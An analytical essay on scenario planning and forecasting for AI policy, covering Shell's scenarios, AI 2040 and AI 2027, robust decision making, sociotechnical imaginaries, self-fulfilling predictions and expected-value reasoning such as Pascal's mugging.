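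Wack's first scenarios failed too. At Shell's French subsidiary, his team built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market. The scenarios pointed to simplistic and conflicting strategies. In 1971 Shell tried four scenarios for the whole group, and its top managers could not use them either. These managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk millions of dollars on drilling. But geologists gave them theories and comparisons for judging a drilling site, and the scenarios offered nothing similar.

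Wack's solution was to separate what was still uncertain from what he called "predetermined elements", the future effects of things that have already happened. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. For oil, this meant studying what each producing country would want. Wack's team expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so they concluded that Iran would stop trying to pump more oil and try to charge more for it.

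Arab producers cut oil supplies in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of this crisis and several later shocks, including the fall of the Soviet Union. Wack's own account supports a smaller claim. All four of the 1971 scenarios assumed that producing countries would raise their share of oil revenue in 1975, when an existing agreement was due for renegotiation. The most important finding, that buyers would soon be competing for scarce oil, came from forecasting studies that Shell had done before it adopted scenarios. The scenarios seem to have helped managers take seriously what the company's planners already expected.

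*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archives, describes how Wack and his follower Peter Schwartz built up the legend. It also shows that Shell gave its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to warn them about OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Shell therefore used the scenarios to persuade as well as to plan, which makes their success hard to measure. Shell is also only one company, and business schools might not teach its story if the oil price had fallen in 1973.

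### Exploratory and normative scenarios

Shell's scenarios were exploratory, meaning they described what could happen, whereas normative scenarios describe what should happen and how people might bring it about. *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, is also exploratory and combines six major uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any new British policy so that officials can add a proposal to each future and see what difference it makes.

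Planners usually require an exploratory scenario to be plausible, meaning roughly that people can see a believable way it could happen, given what they know. A plausible scenario can still be very improbable, because a long chain of believable steps is unlikely to happen in full. An outcome can also be probable before anyone has a plausible account of how it will happen, as when a spectator expects Deep Blue to win without knowing how.

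In a 2014 paper, the scenario researchers Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin contrasted probability and plausibility as standards for judging scenarios. A scenario's probability is usually estimated from past data or a model, while its plausibility depends on whether its users can believe in it, and so partly on who they are. Wack noticed this at Shell, where he always included a scenario without surprises because managers would otherwise have rejected the whole set as alien. Ramírez and Selin were satisfied with neither standard and suggested that planners also look for scenarios that make people usefully uncomfortable and show them what they don't know.

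The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a stricter test with climate change in mind. It sorts claims about the future into those shown to be consistent with present knowledge, those shown to conflict with it, and those not shown to do either. For example, a scenario in which ordinary chips use less energy than Landauer's limit allows conflicts with known physics. A software-only intelligence explosion and a gradual slowdown are both consistent with the measured returns to research, because estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold.

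A planner who ignores Betz's unresolved claims may overlook a danger only because nobody has modelled it yet, while one who accepts them all has to prepare for almost anything. Betz proposes reporting these claims separately, so that readers can see which possibilities have support and which ones nobody has yet ruled out. This is more honest than calling them all "plausible", but it rarely shortens the list much in politics, where what we know in 2026 is consistent with an AI treaty in 2029 and also with a war.

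### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

*The future of AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, shows how much judgement goes into a list of plausible futures. The team narrowed 25 factors down to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would agree to binding limits on AI development. Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

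The five scenarios each have two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", developers run short of data and AI settles into narrow uses. In "Big AI", a few companies run capable AI agents and come to dominate the market. Others cover rivalry between governments and a rapid takeoff.

The team discarded combinations for very different reasons. It rejected an arms race without automated AI research on the grounds that AI "would likely not escalate as a national security priority", which is a judgement of probability without a number. It also dropped futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, and said it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer anything from how many of the ten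 endings go badly.

The team also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. But both would be true if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, at least if "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. The consistency check therefore seems to have removed a possible future by accident. Betz's test might have caught this, because it requires someone to show the contradiction.

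One of the Centre for Future Generations' main conclusions, that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is itself a forecast. The Centre also recommends that governments combine scenarios with specific, quantified projections. Events have since made some of its five scenarios less likely than others. In "Plateau", progress has flattened by late 2026, but at that time METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Centre never predicted that "Plateau" would happen, so this finding doesn't refute it, but anyone using the scenarios today should pay less attention to it than in 2025.

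### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The main objection to scenario planning is that scenarios without probabilities give little guidance. A minister with one budget can't prepare fully for five scenarios. If nobody will say which are more likely, the minister may spread the money thinly or plan for whichever scenario is most comfortable.

Sarma and colleagues reply that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing AI scenarios the same way, by asking which are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to cope with unprepared. This is sensible, but it still requires some judgement of probability, since the same planners spend almost nothing preparing for an invasion from Canada because they think it far less likely.

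A more systematic answer is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in their 2003 RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on which model, probabilities or values to use. An analyst uses a computer to generate a very large number of futures and looks for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely one.

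One way to compare policies is by regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have achieved in that future. The table shows invented scores out of 100 for three AI policies in each of three futures, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Steady progress for decades | Intelligence explosion by 2030 | Largest regret |
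|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 90 (0) | 70 (5) | 0 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare to slow down if necessary | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Halt large training runs now | 50 (40) | 45 (30) | 60 (0) | 40 |

Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is the best policy in only one of the three futures. Reaching this result required no probabilities, but it did require choosing which futures to include. Suppose we add a fourth future, in which the explosion comes so fast that preparation is useless, and carrying on and preparing both score 0 while halting scores 60. The largest regret from preparing rises to 60, and halting becomes the recommended policy, however unlikely the fourth future is. Deciding to include that future therefore takes the place of assigning it a probability.

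The method is more convincing when analysts use it to find out which disagreements matter. Preparing scores 10 points lower than carrying on if progress stalls and 40 points higher if there is an explosion. If we leave out the steady future, where preparing is slightly better anyway, preparing scores higher on average than carrying on when the chance of an explosion is above 20%. Halting scores higher than preparing only when that chance is above 60%. Two advisers who put the chance at 30% and 50% can therefore both recommend preparing without resolving their disagreement.

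Lempert and his colleagues also favour policies that change as evidence comes in. In their main example, on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, every fixed policy they tried did badly in some futures. A policy that set targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive did well in many more. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest agreeing beforehand on signals that would make a government revise its plans for AI. One signal is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Such signals are useful only if they appear while the government still has time to act.

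### *AI 2040*

The Centre for Future Generations started from possible combinations of events and asked what governments might face. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, starts from a goal and tells one story about reaching it. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

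Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alarmed by the speed of progress, the US president offers China a joint system of regulation. The two countries control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. By 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

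Alexander explains that the writers made America wise "by narrative fiat" but required its rivals to behave believably. Some fiat is reasonable, because a story meant to test a policy has to assume that someone adopts it, just as a drug trial is uninformative unless the patients take the drug. It is harder to decide how much else the writers may assume.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the team assumed far too much, and that a stress test cannot take for granted the political change the policy depends on. An American president can't do all this alone, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the objections and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Friedman also doubts the bargain with China. The team expects China to agree partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it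 catch up, but that benefit to China would make the deal hard for Washington to accept. The plan also puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and treats those countries as having little say in the matter.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers the claim that America or China would never carry out the plan with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to find an alternative if they are right. He adds that political change often looks hopelessly naive until the reasons for it become compelling. This is a fair defence of the plan as a goal, but he gives no reason to think the plan would survive ten years of elections and lawsuits. Friedman has the better argument on that point. It is reasonable to assume that one president makes a wise choice, but not that every American institution supports it for a decade.

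The team considers its plan unlikely. Friedman reports that individual members give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that the team's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20% for the broader category of Plan A "or something like it". Even if the plan goes ahead, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. A policymaker can learn from these estimates, but not from the story alone, that the team is recommending a gamble because it thinks the alternatives are worse.

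A story with a hopeful beginning and realistic complications is also hard to read as advice. Mowshowitz quotes Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, as objecting that readers can't easily tell which events the writers want and which they included for realism. The handover of some government powers to AI around 2040 could be either. The Centre doesn't recommend any of its five scenarios, which avoids this confusion but makes them much less useful for choosing a policy.

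### Writing a story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* partly to test its own proposals. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could get more of what they want by acting differently.

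Writing a scenario can show that some proposals have no content. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what to do in the following year, when China starts its own emergency programme and the winner must decide whether to sabotage it, share the technology or do nothing. Other proposals depend on a poor comparison with the past. Retraining helped workers whom earlier machines had displaced, but AI that can do all office work might soon be able to do the jobs that office workers retrain for.

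The test also changed the team's own plan. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had built a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and developing it became one of their priorities in real life. After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the plot until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would make a deal easier to reach.

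Writing the story can expose a missing step or a contradiction, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy would work. A plausible success story shows at most one route to a good outcome, and a determined writer can find one for almost any policy by arranging events to suit it. The team accepts this and compares the story to a blueprint, which a builder should have to submit but which doesn't guarantee the contract. For small policies, the team also suggests asking how far the writer had to change the expected course of events to make the policy matter. That is a good question, but answering it requires a judgement about probability.

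Failing the test is not conclusive either. The team's example is a law making AI companies liable for harm, which does little in the world of *AI 2027*, where two companies are racing and neither can safely stop. The team grants that the same law might work well in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI products. The result depends on which future the writer places the policy in, so a fair test needs several futures, like the columns of the regret table. Brookings (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to stick with their first estimate of a risk.

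Asking whether everyone in the story follows their own interests has limits too. One reader told the AI Futures Project that the check fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, and cited recent American tariffs. The team replied that a plan may depend on someone behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that they probably will. Another reader pointed out that a story can rest on the unstated assumption that someone has the authority to stop a project when nobody does, which is close to Friedman's complaint about *AI 2040*.

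Writers can make the test harder by giving up control of the other characters. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, each player pursues the goals of their own role. Someone who proposes a treaty then has to persuade a player whose job is to protect China's interests.

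## Shared pictures of the future and their effect on the present

Someone who plays China in a tabletop exercise arrives with ideas about what China wants, and the other players usually share them. Scenario writers also start from ideas that nobody around them thinks to question. Some of these ideas come from "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term scholars of science and society use for shared pictures of a future that people expect technology to bring.

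Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for the way a country's scientific projects fit its idea of itself. Jasanoff broadened it in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", as Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne describe in *Shaping the future*. By this definition, many people must share a picture of a future they want, institutions must build it into things like budgets and laws, and officials or executives must keep presenting it in public. In an early research proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote that imaginaries both describe futures people could reach and prescribe which ones they ought to reach.

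A forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will end scarcity by 2050. A scenario writer might describe a town in 2050 where nobody needs to work, next to another where most people are poor. A company might use the idea that AI will end scarcity in an advertisement and drop it a year later if it didn't sell anything. The idea becomes an imaginary once a finance ministry plans pensions around it, schools prepare children for it, and politicians who otherwise disagree all assume it will happen.

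### Nuclear power in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim's original study, *Containing the Atom* (2009), compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean government promoted "atoms for development", presenting reactors as a way to build up the nation. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

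South Korean law also reflected this picture. In 1972 President Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution with a new article that called for promoting science and technology for the sake of the economy. *Containing the Atom* gives the limits on a nuclear operator's liability for an accident. South Korea's limit was about $6 million in 1975 and 50 billion won, or roughly $40 million, in 2001, while the American total was $10 billion. South Korea was poorer and had fewer reactors to share the cost, but by 2001 its income per person was about a third of the American figure, while its limit was about 1/250 of the American total. Wealth alone doesn't explain a gap that large. A government that sees reactors mainly as a route to growth has a reason to keep their owners' costs down, though an ordinary industry lobby would want the same thing.

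A shared picture of the future can outlast the science behind it. In 2005 investigators found that Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist, had fabricated his results on stem cells from cloned human embryos. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, nearly 70% of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the homegrown technology to produce cloned embryos. Many had seen the work above all as proof that their country could lead the world in science, and they still wanted that future after the fraud was exposed.

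### AGI as inevitable, as a race and as abundance

People constantly describe AGI as inevitable, as the prize in a race, or as a source of abundance, and they often combine these three pictures. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". People who use the slogan "Beat China to AGI" assume that somebody will build it and that whoever builds it first will benefit.

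Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman's has about a thousand words and few qualifications, while Amodei's is ten times as long and full of them. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer denies being a prophet, then prophesies.
- He presents AGI as the next step in human history.
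- He admits to real risks, but within a hopeful story.
- He implies that companies like his are essential to a good outcome, without dwelling on the fact that they are businesses.

Barkett argues that two rivals have good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably comes partly from the position their companies are in. That is reasonable, but two people who sincerely believed the same evidence would also write similar essays. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may have contributed, and that a close reading of the essays can't show how readers reacted.

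The essays also fit the definition of an imaginary only partly. Scholars call a future promoted by a small group close to a technology a "vanguard vision", and it becomes an imaginary only if wider society takes it up. Wider society has only partly taken up this one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a study of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act, in which different groups held conflicting pictures of AI. The vanguard has not kept to one picture either. Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down two years after his essay, although Barkett writes that futures in which AGI develops at a different pace "simply do not appear" once an imaginary has settled.

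### What *AI 2027* holds fixed

Scenario writers have to choose who acts, what can change and how the scenario may end. A shared picture of the future makes some of these choices feel obvious, so writers may not notice making them. One way to find these choices is to list what stays the same throughout a finished scenario.

The main actors in *AI 2027* are a leading American company, its Chinese rival, their governments and the AI systems themselves. Voters, courts and other countries can react, but they don't change the course of events. AI's abilities, the supply of computing power and the leading company's security all vary, but the returns to research never fall far enough to halt progress. Both endings contain a superintelligence. Progress doesn't level off in either, and countries don't agree to stop permanently at a lower level of ability.

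A list of what a scenario holds fixed helps readers see which assumptions would change the conclusion if they varied. It doesn't refute the scenario, since every scenario has to hold something fixed. Giving Canada a larger part would probably change little, but lower returns to research would remove the explosion. The Centre for Future Generations let returns to research vary, which is how it arrived at its "Plateau" scenario.

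*AI 2027* dropped an ending in which governments cooperated, but a year later the same team built *AI 2040* around such an agreement. The team still thought it unlikely, but had started from what governments should do rather than what they probably would do. Someone who had read only *AI 2027* could easily have concluded that there was no cooperative future to consider.

### Beliefs about history

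The returns to research are partly measurable, but Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AGI depend mostly on beliefs about history and technological change that no experiment can settle. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak version.

| Camp | Strong version | Weak version |
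|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | People can predict it, but transformationalists use the wrong curves (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

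Fisher and Severini then set out three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, even if only by assumption. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could we recognise it? How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology? And will innovations come faster than the obstacles to further progress, keep pace with them or fall behind?

The data alone can't settle whether growth will continue or level off. Modis, who accuses Kurzweil of seeing exponential growth everywhere, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has passed 90%. Modis had assumed that growth would flatten, much as Kurzweil assumes it will continue.

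But the three questions are not equally philosophical. The AI Futures Project defines its milestone by whether a company would choose a machine over a team of researchers, and that choice depends little on whether the machine truly understands anything. The question of whether innovations will outpace obstacles is close to the comparison of λ and β in the growth models, and a few more years of company data should narrow the estimates. Fisher and Severini's point is much stronger for predictions about later centuries, for which no such data will arrive in time.

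They also argue that believing AGI is inevitable helps bring it about. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, declining to build it only lets someone else build it first. Governments and companies that accept this will race, and their spending brings AGI closer.

A small calculation shows how belief alone can change the decision. Suppose a government values a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 5 and a world where only its rival has it at −10. It values joining the race at 0, because it might win or lose. If it thinks the rival will go ahead with probability p, staying out is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, which equals 5 − 15p. It does better to stay out if p is below one third and to race if p is above. Two governments that each put the other's chance at 20% will both hold back. If a confident prediction raises both estimates to 50%, both will race, although nothing about the technology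 has changed. (The values are invented.)

A government that expects AGI very soon has reason to race only if it also thinks that winning would be good for it and that it can't stop its rival. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AGI very soon but want a pause, because they think the winner might lose control of what it had built.

### From "if" to "since"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that confident talk about future technology did a different kind of harm by using up attention. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is about nanotechnology and proposals to enhance human beings, but people now make the same complaint about AI. Nordmann describes an argument that begins with "if" and a remote possibility. The second half of the sentence then treats that possibility as a fact that demands a response, as though "if this happens" meant "since this will happen".

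His clearest example is about ageing. If people could ever conquer it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder, which is a legitimate hypothetical question. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed becomes an accomplice to murder, and supporting the research becomes a duty even though nobody has provided any evidence for it.

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource and objects to using it on futures that nobody has good reason to expect. For instance, while ethicists debated mind-reading machines, doctors were already using brain electrodes to change patients' moods. He contrasts such debates with the response to global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then asked how to slow it.

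Arguments about AI get shortened in the same way. The projection "If software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, one company might gain a decisive lead" becomes "One company is about to gain a decisive lead, so the government must take it over," which drops the condition. The remedy is to restore the condition and ask for evidence that it holds.

Nordmann's sense of which futures were credible has not held up well, though. He quoted Bostrom's 2006 warning that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and treated it as another "incredible" future distracting from the present. With 24 years left until 2050, Bostrom's cautious claim now looks right. If society had followed Nordmann's advice, it would have started thinking about human-level AI later than it did.

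In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would have no ethical guidance when they most needed it, and ethics would lose some of its most important projects. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction, because people should attend to whatever matters most, whether or not it is current or likely. Her reply is a convincing argument against a ban on speculation, but it doesn't remove Nordmann's worry about scarce attention. Someone still has to judge how much a remote possibility matters, and it is easy to overrate an exciting one.

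Nordmann suggests checking whether a vision underlies research that somebody is currently funding, which is a better test than his own intuition. Automated AI research clearly passes in 2026, since companies are paying for it and measuring it, but detailed plans for governing a galaxy of digital minds do not.

### Reading a vision for what it reveals about the present

Armin Grunwald, a physicist turned philosopher, has headed the German parliament's office of technology assessment since 2002 (Grunwald and Frigo 2026, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?*). He thinks even far-fetched visions deserve study because people act on them. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, he points out that nobody can observe the future. We have only "present futures", the images of it that people hold now, which change as the present changes.

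One of Grunwald's examples is the molecular assembler, a machine that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986 for building any object atom by atom. Grunwald considers it physically impossible, and nobody has come any closer to building one. The idea still helped make nanotechnology a research field, and the American government named its nanotechnology programme "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". In another case, Germany spent about seven billion marks on a reactor at Kalkar that was supposed to open the way to almost unlimited nuclear energy. That vision shaped budgets and protests for years. Builders finished the reactor, but public support had collapsed after Chernobyl, and it never produced any electricity.

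Grunwald therefore proposes assessing a vision like any other human product. An assessor asks who made it, why and for whom, then separates the established knowledge in it from assumptions and value judgements. With Amodei's essay, for example, an assessor might separate the claims about biology from the hope that liberal democracy will prevail permanently, which Amodei calls "eternal 1991". That hope is some evidence of what an American executive feared losing in 2024, but very weak evidence about the politics of 2100.

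This approach is most useful when forecasts are least reliable. If experts' visions of the distant future contradict one another, readers may learn no more from them than how the values behind them compare. The approach is poorly suited to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, because the urgent question there is whether the number is right. It can also give too much attention to famous visionaries, a problem that *On "not having a future"* finds in earlier work on nanotechnology.

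### Predictions that change their own outcome

Because people act on predictions, a prediction can affect whether it comes true. In the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The sociologist Robert Merton described the effect in 1948. Nordmann gives Moore's law as another case, because the computer industry used it as a roadmap and worked to keep up with it. A self-defeating prediction prevents the event it predicts, as when engineers repair a dam because they were warned it would burst.

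A forecast of AGI might attract money and talent, which would bring AGI forward, or alarm governments into delaying it. Both possibilities make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst knows that each of many dams has a 60% chance of bursting if nobody acts, and says so.

| What happens after the forecast of 60% | Share of dams that burst | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
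|---|---|---|
| The analyst keeps it secret | 60% | 0.24 |
| Engineers read it and repair some of the dams | 30% | 0.30 |
| Owners read it, give up and stop maintenance | 80% | 0.20 |

The analyst has the same knowledge in all three rows. But the score after the useful warning is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, while the score after the harmful warning is the best of the three.

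A forecaster can try to allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose the risk starts at 60% and falls by half a point for every percentage point in the published forecast. The forecaster should then publish 40%, because that forecast produces a risk of 40%. Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. If a government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, then any forecast of at least 50% produces a risk of 10% and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 60%, so every possible forecast is wrong.

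Forecasters can avoid this problem by adding a condition. The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown comes, nobody will be able to score those dates as right or wrong. But such a condition also gives forecasters an excuse. Someone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning prevented it, which is believable only if they can point to people who acted on the warning and explain how those actions reduced the danger. The problem hardly arises for many short-range forecasts, since a published guess about next year's benchmark scores is unlikely to change them much.

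### Measured effects and asserted ones

Researchers can fairly easily test whether stories about AI change what people think. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editorial applies Nordmann's complaint to AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines.

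The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly too. One result from the second experiment suggested that the headlines distracted people from present harms, whose perceived impact fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests and disappeared in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

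This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't immediately reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effect of years of coverage, nor did they measure how experts spend their time and funders their money, which was Nordmann's concern. An ethicist with one research grant may have to choose between two dangers, even if the public can worry about both.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results supported this. Some of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. But expressing concern in a survey takes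 much less commitment than joining a campaign.

Effects on policy are harder to establish. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited experts' warnings of an existential threat and said, "We must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini note that he presented one side of a divided field as the view of experts in general. His words show that the warning reached him and affected how he justified his proposals, but not that he would have proposed anything different without it.

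Broader claims have less evidence behind them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that promises about AGI control what people can say about the future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that rival interpretations of AI can create coalitions and political demands. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures the effect. Fisher and Severini's claim that belief in inevitability drives the race is also an argument from incentives. Total investment can't confirm it, because investors who saw AI companies' revenue multiply had reason to spend regardless of what they believed about AGI. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a board approved a project because it expected a rival to develop the technology first.

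### Why a convenient picture can still be true

Each side in the debate accuses the other of profiting from its predictions. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that some of those who warn about AI are executives who would make more money if regulation kept out new competitors. Critics of the AI companies reply that talk of inevitable AGI raises the companies' value and makes them look indispensable. Either accusation could be correct without the prediction being false.

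A prediction can serve someone's interests and still be true. A prediction of catastrophe may help established companies, and a prediction of no catastrophe helps investors who want fewer rules, but one of the two must be true.

An interest does reduce how much we learn from hearing someone make a claim. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028, and a company then announces that it will. The company would say so 95% of the time if it were true, and 90% of the time if it were false, because the announcement attracts investors either way. Your estimate should rise from 30% to about 31%. The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 30%. For that, the company would have to be more likely to make the announcement when it was false. (These figures are invented too.)

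Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight than statements that serve it. Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence of sincere worry than an essay about curing disease, although a company near the front might also gain if everyone behind it slowed down. *Technology Futures*, from Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, recommends that anyone who publishes a vision of future technology disclose the interests behind it. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust the speaker, but they still need other evidence to judge the claim.

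Anthropic benefits if people believe that its progress has doubled, so a reader is right not to take its word for it. But the most serious doubts about METR's estimate are about METR's method and would be just as serious if Anthropic had nothing to gain.

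## How much a decision should rest on speculative claims

A reader who thinks METR's estimate is probably right still has to decide what to do about it. How much a claim should count in a decision depends on its probability, but also on what is at stake, how much the action would change and what it would require. Most homeowners buy fire insurance even though they think a fire next year is very unlikely. Astronomers are almost certain that the Sun will burn out, but governments don't prepare for it.

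Economists usually combine probabilities and stakes by calculating an expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a measure costs C whatever happens and has a benefit worth B only if a forecast is right, which has probability p. The measure is worth taking when p × B is greater than C. A forecast with a 5% chance of being right can therefore justify a measure whose benefit would be more than 20 times its cost, but no forecast, however likely, can justify a measure that wouldn't help.

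### Small chances of vast outcomes

This rule gives strange results when the possible benefit is enormous. Suppose a donor can give to a health charity that will certainly save 100 lives, or to a project with a one in a billion chance of saving 10^15 people in the distant future. The project's expected value is a million lives, 10,000 times that of the charity. Even if the project's chance of success is a thousand times smaller, its expected value is 1,000 lives, so the rule still favours a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

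Yudkowsky described an extreme case in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look like the better choice.

### Adjusting an estimate toward a prior

Karnofsky thinks people make an error before they multiply anything, when they mistake a very rough estimate for the expected value. He made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell, which he co-founded, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar.

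One of his examples is a choice between two restaurants. The first has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the second has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, because three good reviews could easily be luck. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

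The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what you would expect before seeing the evidence for this particular case. Karnofsky proposes the same treatment for estimates of how much good an action does. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the new estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The result is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

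For a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to x / (1 + e²), where x is the estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. If e is 1, an estimate of 100 becomes 100/2, or 50. If e is 10, the same estimate becomes 100/101, or about 1.

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging by assuming that a claim of size x has an error of about x. The adjusted value is then x / (1 + x²), which is slightly less than 1/x when x is large. A threat a million times larger than anything in ordinary experience would count for about a millionth of a unit. Someone who took the threat's size literally and gave it a seemingly cautious 0.01% chance would value it at 100 units.

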